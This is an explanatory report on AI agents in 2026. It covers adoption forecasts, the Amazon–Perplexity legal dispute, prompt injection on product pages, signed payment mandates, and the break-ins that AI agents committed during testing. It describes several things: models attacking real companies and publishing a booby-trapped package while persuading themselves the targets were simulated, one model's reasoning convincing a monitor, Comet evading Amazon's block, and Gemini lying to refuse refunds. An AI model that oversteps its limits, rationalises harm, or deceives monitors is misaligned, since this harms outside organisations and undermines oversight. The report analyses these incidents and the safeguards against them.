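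Rules can also require that a person make a decision, and customers may insist on the same. Insurers may refuse to cover losses that an agent causes. According to Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner's $5.95 trillion AI forecast* (2026), Gartner expects limited access to data, difficult integration and unreliable execution to hold back agents that work across vendors' software until 2030. These agents could do much more of a company's work than an agent confined to one program, so the delay would lower the ceiling on adoption for several years, even if these obstacles later disappeared.

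Cheaper ways to verify results would raise the ceilings on adoption, while a serious accident could lower them by leading companies to take back work they had delegated to agents.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

AI capability is hard to predict even one year ahead. In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 by the end of the year. Cotra forecast more than the trend because progress might have sped up, but METR's November estimate was higher still, at about 40 hours.

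In March she raised her January forecast sharply, guessing that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. The January forecast was too low, but the March one now looks too high because METR's figure is well short of 100 hours, although that figure comes from a different set of tasks.

Adoption forecasts are harder to score. In November 2024, Deloitte predicted that 25% of companies using generative AI would start agent pilots or trials in 2025, rising to 50% in 2027. McKinsey's mid-2025 figure, 62% at least experimenting with agents, covers a different group and uses a looser term, but it suggests Deloitte's forecast was too low.

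A year later, Deloitte predicted that as many as 75% of companies might invest in agents in 2026, according to IT Brief New Zealand. That looks about right for large US companies, since 84% told KPMG early in the year that they had deployed agents or were running pilots. But it is far too high for US businesses of all sizes, because only about a quarter use any AI.

In August 2025, Gartner predicted that 40% of enterprise applications would include agents by the end of 2026. That deadline is near, but checking the prediction requires deciding which applications to count and whether each vendor's "agent" is one. Gartner warned in 2025 that many vendors were relabelling chatbots and assistants as agents, and estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors selling agents were genuine. In June 2025 it had predicted that 33% of applications would include agentic AI by 2028, so either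 it became far more optimistic in two months or it used a looser definition in August.

Forecasts of how many companies would try agents have thus tended to be either too low or too vague to be proved wrong. Forecasts of how much work companies will delegate to agents have almost no track record, because few organisations have measured it.

### What each view predicts by 2028

Capability results can test the first premise of the fast view, but they cannot settle the dispute alone, because Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is compatible with rapid progress in the laboratory. If METR's 40-hour horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach about 4,900 hours by the end of 2028, or roughly two and a half working years. If it doubles every seven months, it will reach about 475 hours, or 12 working weeks. If the second premise is correct, other developers, including Google, will report acceleration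 like that METR found at Anthropic. *AI 2027* can be tested sooner, because it forecasts superhuman programmers in early 2027.

The views differ most clearly on what happens inside ordinary companies. The table lists predictions derived from each view for the end of 2028. The predictions for the share of work come from the S-curves.

| Measure | Fast adoption | Slow adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' share of eligible tasks, if it was 10% in 2026 | About 35% | About 14% |
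| Work outside software | Finance and customer service delegate about as much as coding did in 2026 | Coding is still far ahead, except where results are easy to check |
| Human review | Most companies review only exceptions and samples | Most companies still require people to validate outputs |
| Effect on profit | Most companies report one | The share stays near McKinsey's 37% |

Some forecasts for around 2028 will be less useful. Gartner predicts that agents will make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions by then, but there is no agreed way to count such decisions. In a Deloitte survey published in 2026, 74% of leaders expected their organisations to use agents at least moderately within two years. That outcome would fit both views, since a company can use agents moderately while delegating very little to them.

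A better test would be to ask the same companies the same questions each year, including how many cases their agents complete and how many a person checks. The shop could do this with its refund records. If its agent settles 10% of refunds without an employee in 2026, about 14% in 2028 would fit the slow curve, and 35% would fit the fast one.

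## Shopping agents and the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity

A company that deploys an agent can decide which tools it gets and who checks its work, but it has no such control over an agent that somebody else sends to its website. Amazon has been in court over such visits since November 2025 against Perplexity, an AI search company whose Comet browser can shop for its users.

### How Comet shops in a customer's account

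Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains that an agent built into a browser acts as the user and works through the same links, buttons and forms. The site doesn't have to build anything for it. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes how Comet's Assistant handles a request:

1. A user who is logged in to Amazon asks the Assistant to find a product, such as a kettle.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of what the browser shows and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
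3. The servers analyse the screenshots and send back instructions on where to go next.
4. The user's browser carries out the instructions. All requests to Amazon come from the user's own device.

Perplexity says the user's login details stay on that device and never reach its servers, as Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported. Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba objected that Perplexity's terms give it broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories. Both claims may be true, because a company's terms can allow it to collect data that its product doesn't collect.

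### What each company argued

Kaba (2025) set out Amazon's complaints in *Demand to Cease and Desist*, four days before the lawsuit. Kaba wrote that Comet presented itself to Amazon as Google's Chrome browser, and that when Amazon blocked it in August 2025, Perplexity took less than 24 hours to release a version that got around the block. Kaba also wrote that Comet might not choose the best price or delivery method, and that it did not let customers add a product to an existing delivery.

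On 4 November Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping on behalf of a real person, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025).

Perplexity replied that Comet acts for users who have given it access to their accounts, and so has the same permissions they do. It accused Amazon of caring more about showing advertisements than about making shopping easier. In its appeal, covered by PPC Land (2026), Perplexity argued that Amazon's reading of the law would let platforms use criminal statutes against competing technology that their users choose to install.

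The dispute is about whether a user's permission lets an agent enter a site whose owner objects and, separately, whether the agent must identify itself when it enters.

### The rulings so far

On 9 March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop using Comet to buy from Amazon while the case continued. Search Engine Journal reported that the court, at that early stage, rejected the argument that an agent inherits its user's permissions. A week later the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order during Perplexity's appeal (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

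The appeals court threw the order out on 4 August. The anti-hacking law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges held that the Assistant is a tool, not a person. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon directly. The user's browser did, so the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary users criminally liable for using an AI browser.

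Amazon asked for a rehearing on 18 August, according to FindLaw (2026), and the court refused on 10 September. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes Judge Milan Smith's view that an order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

The August ruling decided only whether Perplexity had "accessed" Amazon's computers, so it answers neither question in general. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The result might be different for an agent that bought the same kettle while running on its developer's own servers, even though the shopper and the shop would notice no difference.

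The judges also left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service against users. In an earlier case, the data company hiQ won a Ninth Circuit ruling that collecting public LinkedIn pages was not hacking. But as Ropes & Gray recount, the district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a permanent ban and $500,000 in damages. The reasoning that protects Perplexity could therefore leave its customers more exposed, a problem the law professor Eric Goldman raises in comments on McCarthy's post.

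Amazon has since moved towards contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something its own servers contradicted. If the disputed statement was about which computers contacted Amazon, it concerns the fact on which the August ruling rested.

### Should the site's owner have a veto?

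The best argument for Perplexity is that customers are already entitled to search, compare and buy on Amazon, and the agent does the same things for them. If a dominant shop can turn customers away because of the software they use, it can decide which assistants succeed, and it has a reason to prefer ones that show its advertisements. Identifying its agent would not have solved this for Perplexity, because Amazon had told the company before Comet's release that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products. EFF, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity, adds that large companies often use the anti-hacking law to intimidate small developers.

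Amazon's best argument is that customers can give permission only for what is theirs. They can let an agent spend their money, but they can't commit Amazon to handling the returns when the agent buys the wrong thing. Kaba's letter cites an earlier Perplexity service that placed orders in 2024 through a few Amazon accounts Perplexity managed itself, which risked making returns difficult for customers. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is imperfect because a Comet user has an Amazon account and remains Amazon's direct customer.

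The case for having agents identify themselves is stronger than the case for letting shops veto them. A shop that knows an agent placed an order can investigate mistakes, ask the buyer to confirm an unusual purchase, and slow down software that sends too many requests. Identification is also technically feasible. Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs its requests so that sites can recognise it. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking bots, so it benefits when agents are easy to recognise.

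But if shops respond to identification by blocking every agent, developers who disguise their agents will win customers from those who don't. Requiring agents to identify themselves would probably work only if there were also some limit on when a dominant shop may refuse them. The courts in this case have not considered combining the two rules.

For now, technical blocks largely determine which agents can shop on a site. In September Amazon blocked Muse, an assistant from Meta, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating Amazon's conditions. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself, so Amazon evidently detected it some other way. The small shop with the refund agent probably couldn't do the same. A customer's agent could send the shop a complaint about a broken kettle, and the shop's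 agent could issue a refund, without a person reading either message.

### A hostile product page

A shopping agent's model receives product descriptions and reviews written by strangers together with the buyer's request, and it must distinguish instructions from information. A seller can exploit this by planting a prompt injection in a product description, and the buyer may never notice.

The harm depends on the agent's tools. An agent that can only compare kettles might recommend a bad one, but an agent with access to a logged-in account might buy it or reveal the customer's address. An honest seller can also lose a sale, and the shop may have to deal with the dispute. Kaba's letter cites 2025 press reports that Comet was vulnerable to such attacks. In one security test, Comet followed a link in an obvious phishing email and asked its user for bank login details.

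Developers have since reduced the risk. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* (November 2025) reported that attacks by an automated system that adapted its methods succeeded about 1% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 in the company's browser extension. The figure is a year old and comes from the company that sells the product, so it is a weak guide to how well Comet or the newest agents would resist attacks.

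Even at a 1% success rate, there is a 63% chance that at least one attack will succeed over 100 hostile pages, if the attempts are independent. Most shoppers would encounter far fewer hostile pages, but an attacker can show the same text to thousands of agents and needs only a few to follow it.

### What a signed payment authorisation proves

One way to limit the damage is to make the agent carry proof of what the buyer authorised. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 with more than 60 other organisations. Its first version calls these signed authorisations mandates. Suppose a buyer wants an agent to order a kettle overnight:

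1. The buyer asks for an electric kettle for at most 60 dollars, from either of two shops, by Friday. The agent turns this into an intent mandate, which states the conditions and when the authorisation expires.
2. The buyer reviews the mandate and signs it with a cryptographic key on their device. Any later change to the text would make the signature invalid.
3. The agent takes the mandate to a shop, which returns a signed cart with the exact kettle, price and delivery details.
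4. The shop checks that the buyer's signature is valid, the mandate hasn't expired and the order meets its conditions. A buyer who is present signs the final cart instead.
5. The payment network receives a separate mandate, which shows that an agent took part and whether the buyer was present. The buyer's bank can use this when it decides whether to approve the payment.

The limits cap the loss but don't ensure a good choice. If a hostile page leads the agent to order a 900-dollar coffee machine, the order fails the check, but an order for a poor kettle at 59 dollars passes.

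The signature also can't prove that the mandate matches what the buyer wanted. Someone who wanted a kettle with temperature control may have signed a mandate that omits this feature, because the agent wrote it and the buyer only skimmed it. Approval fatigue, which Anthropic saw in its test of permission prompts, could lead many buyers to sign without reading closely. A signed mandate would still help in a dispute by showing whether the agent exceeded its written limits.

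A mandate also does not settle the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity. It records the buyer's consent to a purchase, but Amazon objects that it never consented to the agent.

### Evidence from 177,000 agent tools

*How are AI agents used* (Stein, 2026) studies which tools people make available to agents. Its data cover the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to software. An MCP server is a small program that offers an agent one or more tools, for example to search for tickets or send cryptocurrency.

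Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, collected public servers from the code-sharing site GitHub and the registry Smithery. Removing duplicates and unsuitable entries left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the tools into three groups: those that read data, analyse it, or change something outside the agent. As a check, fourteen people each labelled 100 tools, and they agreed with the model 81% of the time.

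Tools that take actions rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months. Most of the growth came from general tools that let an agent operate a browser or computer. These are harder to govern than single-purpose tools because an agent can use the same browser tool to read a review or place an order.

Downloads are an imperfect measure of use because they record installations, and only 3,854 of the servers had download data. Stein also counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server, so a browser server with 20 action tools adds 20 uses even if the agent calls only one. Part of the shift could come from servers that bundle more tools. Only 36% of published tools can act, a share that downloads don't affect.

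The number of servers that can make payments rose 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The total number of public tools grew about 36-fold over the same period, so payment tools roughly kept pace. More worryingly, Stein found a trend towards tools for cryptocurrency payments, which are harder to reverse and less closely regulated than card payments. Finance also had more action tools than one would expect from other high-stakes occupations.

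The payment count leaves out agents like Comet, which don't need a specialised payment tool because they can use a shop's ordinary checkout. As general browser tools spread, counts of specialised payment tools will leave out more of what agents buy.

### A trillion-dollar forecast

McKinsey's *The agentic commerce opportunity* (October 2025) forecasts that agents could orchestrate up to $1 trillion of US consumer retail revenue in 2030. That is close to the Census Bureau's figure of about $1.2 trillion for all US online retail in 2024. "Orchestrate" is loose enough to include sales in which an agent guides the choice and a person pays. The $1 trillion is also a ceiling, and McKinsey sells advice to retailers who may worry about being left behind.

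In early 2026, agents were used mostly for things other than shopping. In Stein's data, tools for software and other IT work made up 94% of downloads, and tools for business management, finance and customer service together made up about 4%. Shopping is only a small part of that 4%, and an installed tool may never be used to buy anything.

The value of orders that agents place themselves would be a better test of McKinsey's forecast. Shops can't measure that reliably while some agents pass as ordinary browsers, so the dispute over identification also affects whether anyone can check the forecast in 2030.

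## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents and the changes developers proposed

In 2026, agents that AI companies were running internally broke into outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to enter, unlike Comet, which a customer had sent to Amazon. The companies often found out weeks or months later by searching old records.

The first case to become widely known involved Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the platform's live systems. According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, the intrusion lasted days, and OpenAI did not notice it until well after the threat had been contained and the FBI had been alerted.

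### The Medicare portal

A month before that disclosure, another OpenAI agent had broken into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body, then turned to the Medicare site, run by the agency Services Australia.

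The dates below come from documents tabled in the Australian parliament and summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident, after a review covering "billions" of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, at an address meant for security tips from the public |
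| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw in its portal |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learn of the breach |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public |

The known harm is small. OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or passwords. Albanese also said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). However, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three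 other government systems might have been compromised.

*Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Albanese complained more about the delay. OpenAI's email arrived 83 days after the break-in. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to discover the break-in and at least 29 to report it. Nothing stopped the agent when it went from looking up figures to breaking in, and OpenAI learned of it only from the later review.

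### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

Anthropic tests how well its models can hack before it releases them, so that it knows which safeguards they need. All four of its incidents happened in exercises built by an outside partner, Irregular. In each exercise, the model receives a fictional scenario and must break into a target machine to find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had left off its usual safeguards against hacking because they would have interfered with the measurement.

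The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. They also didn't say which systems were off limits. Anthropic published an assessment of all four cases in September.

| Model | What it did | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | No more severe than the other cases, on a preliminary assessment |
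| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target | Took passwords and user data, and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a booby-trapped package in a public library of Python software | 15 real systems installed it, and the model used one system's credentials to enter a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Reached an account unrelated to the exercise, then stopped |

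The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Mythos 5 noted early that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026. Opus 4.7 recognised it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. The research model stopped once it realised its target was real. This may have been luck, because the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the record.

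Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers the first three cases the company found, the earliest from April. The company began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, and found all three the next day. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its report on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then hadn't noticed anything.

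The search had missed a set of records. Anthropic did not find the January break-in involving Opus 4.6 until August, while it was collecting material for an independent investigation by METR, and disclosed it in September.

Anthropic warned the organisations affected in the first three cases three days after it found the incidents, much faster than OpenAI did. It was no better at finding incidents, since its earliest cases went unnoticed for longer than the Medicare breach.

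### Why the published counts give no rate

Other developers found similar cases. In August, CNN reported that Meta had confirmed a break-in (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). In September, The Indian Express reported three break-ins by Google's model (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*). By 16 October, according to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June (*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

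These counts don't show that OpenAI's agents misbehave more than other companies' agents, or that May and June were unusually bad. Those comparisons require rates, which depend on the number of runs in which an incident could have happened. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs that might have had internet access and found six in which the model had broken into real systems, or about one in 23,500. Its later search covered roughly 481 million records of many kinds and found seven such runs, or about one in 69 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower, although the models hadn't become safer between the two searches. Most of the added records presumably came from work in which the model had no chance or reason to attack anyone.

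The number of incidents is uncertain too. In the later search, software picked out 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. Any break-in that the software or Claude missed is not in the count. Companies may also count incidents differently. Anthropic's four incidents spanned seven runs, and a single run affected 15 systems.

A company that searches thoroughly will publish more incidents than one that does not, so a low count can mean the company barely looked. Even a reliable incident rate from these tests wouldn't apply to a shop's refund agent, because the tested models lacked the safeguards of released products and were told to attack a target.

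### Reckless models or careless companies

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models seemed to believe everything around them was simulated. By September it had changed its mind. It now thinks the models showed biased reasoning, by interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing, and recklessness, by being willing to cause harm to complete a task. It also admits it relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

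The best evidence for this comes from experiments on the Mythos 5 case. Anthropic restarted the model at various points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the run, without the work leading up to them, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. The model could therefore interpret the evidence correctly, but did so less often partway through a task.

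Anthropic then built a simulated exercise that had no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% may overstate how often they would attack a real target.

The tendency may come partly from training. If a practice task rewards cheating, a model can learn to get results by any available means. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies' systems. It misbehaved less before this training. Still, Anthropic found no single cause for the real incidents.

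Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of the AI industry, argue that the companies failed at ordinary security. Much of the evidence supports them. Anthropic's models didn't have to escape, because the connection was open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed. The models got into the three companies investigated in July with basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords. McKerchar, of the security firm Sophos, also concludes in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that long-established security basics decided the outcome. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. Gebru and Bender's view also keeps attention on the companies, which can change their procedures and answer for the damage.

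Lapses in ordinary security explain less of the other incidents. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face through a previously unknown flaw. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in one of its own tests, but the model took actions that the institute hadn't authorised.

The Medicare case matters most for companies that use agents, because OpenAI's agent broke into the portal while researching medical spending, a task that many offices would give to an agent. However, the agent lacked the safeguards of a public model, which might have stopped it, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

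Each explanation is probably right about a different part of the problem. Weak security let Anthropic's models reach real systems, and recklessness helps explain why the models attacked those systems. If a developer fixed only its security, it would release a model that was still reckless, and customers couldn't seal the model off because it needs live systems to do its work. Relying only on better training would mean trusting the developer's own tests to show that the training had worked, and Anthropic's tests before release showed no sign of misbehaviour this serious.

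Anthropic's explanation also supports the slower development that the company advocates. METR, which has access to the company's records and staff for its investigation, should provide a more independent view.

### Isolated tests, limited access and prompt warnings

Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow these steps:

1. Run hacking tests in a closed environment without internet access by default, and check that it is closed before every evaluation.
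2. Have the model itself try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and ideally inside a second closed environment.
3. Confirm that the exercise can be solved. Agents often look for other routes when the target is offline.
4. State which systems and actions are allowed, and phrase the limits as instructions.
5. Monitor the run live, and end it if the agent goes beyond those limits.

The wording in the fourth step matters because someone may leave a connection open. "You should not access the internet" would still apply, but "You do not have internet access" would be false, and the model would then have a reason to treat whatever it finds online as fake.

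The fifth step works only if the agent can't persuade the monitor that its behaviour is acceptable. Anthropic tested several monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but a monitor that reads the model's reasoning after a run missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's argument that everything was simulated convinced the monitor too. A shop that checks its refund agent should therefore compare each payment with the order and the policy, rather than with the agent's explanation.

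A shop can also isolate its own tests. Before it lets the refund agent handle real customers, it can give the agent invented orders and a payment tool that can't move money. The shop should then attempt a payment itself to confirm that no money leaves the account.

Some agents can't work in isolation. OpenAI's agent needed the internet to research medical spending, so the company would have had to limit which sites the agent could use or what it could send to them. Such limits apply the principle of least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its current task needs.

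Anthropic applies the same principle internally, because an agent that behaved like Mythos 5 could do great damage if it could reach customers' data or the weights, the files that contain a trained model. The company has reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to either, and its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default. It also temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Most of this happened before July. Anthropic admits that it overlooked evaluations in this effort, especially those run by outside partners, even though these used models without the usual safeguards.

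Developers also need a deadline for warning the organisations their agents affect. Anthropic gave such warnings within three days of finding its first cases. If OpenAI had done so within three days of 12 August, Services Australia would have heard 26 days earlier, but still 57 days after the break-in. If the deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, the company also needs a duty to search its records regularly, because it could otherwise delay the deadline by not looking.

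The warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for public tips, and the Australian government then took further days to pass it to senior officials. A developer could contact the agency's security chief directly and copy in the national cyber security authority.

The owner of a system can start fixing the vulnerability once they know the date, the system and the method of the attack, even if they don't know why the agent attacked. Companies may prefer to wait to report a break-in until they understand what happened, since early reports can be wrong. Anthropic had to correct its July account in September.

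### Amodei's plan to slow frontier development

The summer's incidents also strengthened calls to slow the development of the most capable models, known as frontier models. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary (Fortune, 2026). In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

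At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined what a law might require:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
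- Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve future ones, and a qualified agency could make the wait much longer.
- The government could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, following a defined procedure.

Rules that applied only once a model went on sale wouldn't have covered OpenAI's internal agent or the tests Anthropic ran before release. Amodei's proposed rules would take effect before that point. An evaluator inside Anthropic could have asked whether anyone had checked the test environment's internet connection. The disclosure rule would also need a deadline and a duty to warn the victim. Without them, a delay like the one in Australia could happen again.

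The waiting period is meant to keep AI from speeding up its own development too quickly. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that this speedup has already begun. During the wait, researchers would keep using older models while the company studied the new one. The company would presumably spend some of that time on the kind of testing in which Anthropic's break-ins happened, so a wait makes isolation more important.

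Amodei opposes stopping development. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because he thinks authoritarian countries might build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and it can be built safely. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and wants existing liability for harm to continue, according to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

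### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches human values and intentions), according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic has also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

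As an experiment, Anthropic will also adopt a shorter version of the waiting period. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic loses from the delay. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Evaluators with an employee's access could check this against the company's earlier plans.

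The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, used its own forecasting model to estimate the effect of each measure. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives these median results.

| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| 14-day wait after every new model | AI research is fully automated about 2 weeks later, and nearly all office work about 4 weeks later |
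| 60–90-day wait after every new model | AI research is fully automated about 2 months later, and nearly all office work 3.5–5 months later |

The six-week delay has so little effect because other research continues in the meantime. The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it repeats with each new model. Lifland thinks the two-to-three-day figure is slightly too low, but even twice that would be less than a week.

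*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same forecasting model to estimate when AI would become superintelligent, or far more capable than people. It estimated that a 60-day wait would delay this by only about four months, because researchers could keep working with the slightly weaker previous AI model. In September Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two. Both analyses rely on the same forecasting model, whose results are very uncertain, so their agreement adds little confidence. If new AI models contribute less to research than the forecasts assume, keeping them out of research would delay progress less.

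The number of days gained also doesn't capture everything Anthropic's delay could achieve. If its engineers use the six weeks to make the next model's weights much harder to steal, the delay will have served one of its main purposes, even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without it.

### Too little, or a favour to the largest companies

Lifland supports outside testing, embedded evaluators and the waiting period, but he thinks making the risk very small would require many years of slower development, longer than the United States' lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day waiting period so inadequate that it left him almost speechless.

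David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects for the opposite reason. He calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning large companies would shape the rules to their own advantage. He argues that compliance costs would fall hardest on smaller developers (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). In September he had said that product liability, rather than a government approval system, should discipline AI companies (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

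Sacks has a point about costs, because an audit or an embedded evaluator may cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one, which has far more revenue to pay for it. Karpf, who favours regulation, also doubts in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei should set the pace, since his company is winning the race. Applying the rules only to frontier models would protect most small developers, but a new company trying to reach the frontier would still face the full cost.

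A weakness of liability is that victims can sue only if they know about the harm. Services Australia did not know about its break-in for 83 days, and two of the organisations that Claude broke into learned of it from Anthropic. Damages for some copied program files might also be too small to change how OpenAI runs its tests. Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability. If Congress chose liability alone, it would still need to require developers to search their records and tell the people affected.

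## OpenAI's seven practices, tested against wider use

In December 2023, Shavit and colleagues proposed seven practices: judge whether an agent suits the task, limit its actions and require approval, set safe defaults, make its activity understandable, monitor it automatically, make it attributable, and keep it interruptible. Their paper described several safeguards that were missing in the 2026 break-ins, including network controls and closed test environments.

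The paper came out before most of today's agents existed. It presents the practices as a first outline and follows each with open questions. Shavit and colleagues warn that even together, the practices are not enough, and that none stops an attacker from hijacking an agent. Much of the evidence since concerns what happens when there are more agents and people have less time to watch each one.

### Testing for cases that rarely come up

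The first practice is to check that an agent can do the intended task reliably in the conditions it will face. Shavit and colleagues describe an early deployer of an agent for troubleshooting Amazon's cloud services. The deployer tested the agent's information gathering, calculation and reasoning separately. The shop could test whether its refund agent finds the right order, applies the policy and pays the right amount. It would still have to test whole refunds, because an agent that does each step well may combine them badly, for example by paying before it has read the delivery record.

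Rare cases matter more as volume grows. Suppose the agent always mishandles refunds that combine a gift card with a partial return, and that these make up one refund in 10,000. A test of 500 refunds has only a 5% chance of including one, but an agent that settles 1,000 refunds a day will get one about every ten days. The shop can't find every such case by testing before launch, so it also has to keep checking a sample of finished refunds.

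The tests should include cases in which the shop's interest conflicts with the customer's. *IA caloteira* (Magalhães, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 refused refunds and lied to make a profit. A test of only clear-cut refunds might never reveal this. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes other failures of leading models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. A small shop can't test for all of these failures. The developer is better placed to test a model's general tendencies, while the shop knows its own policy and customers.

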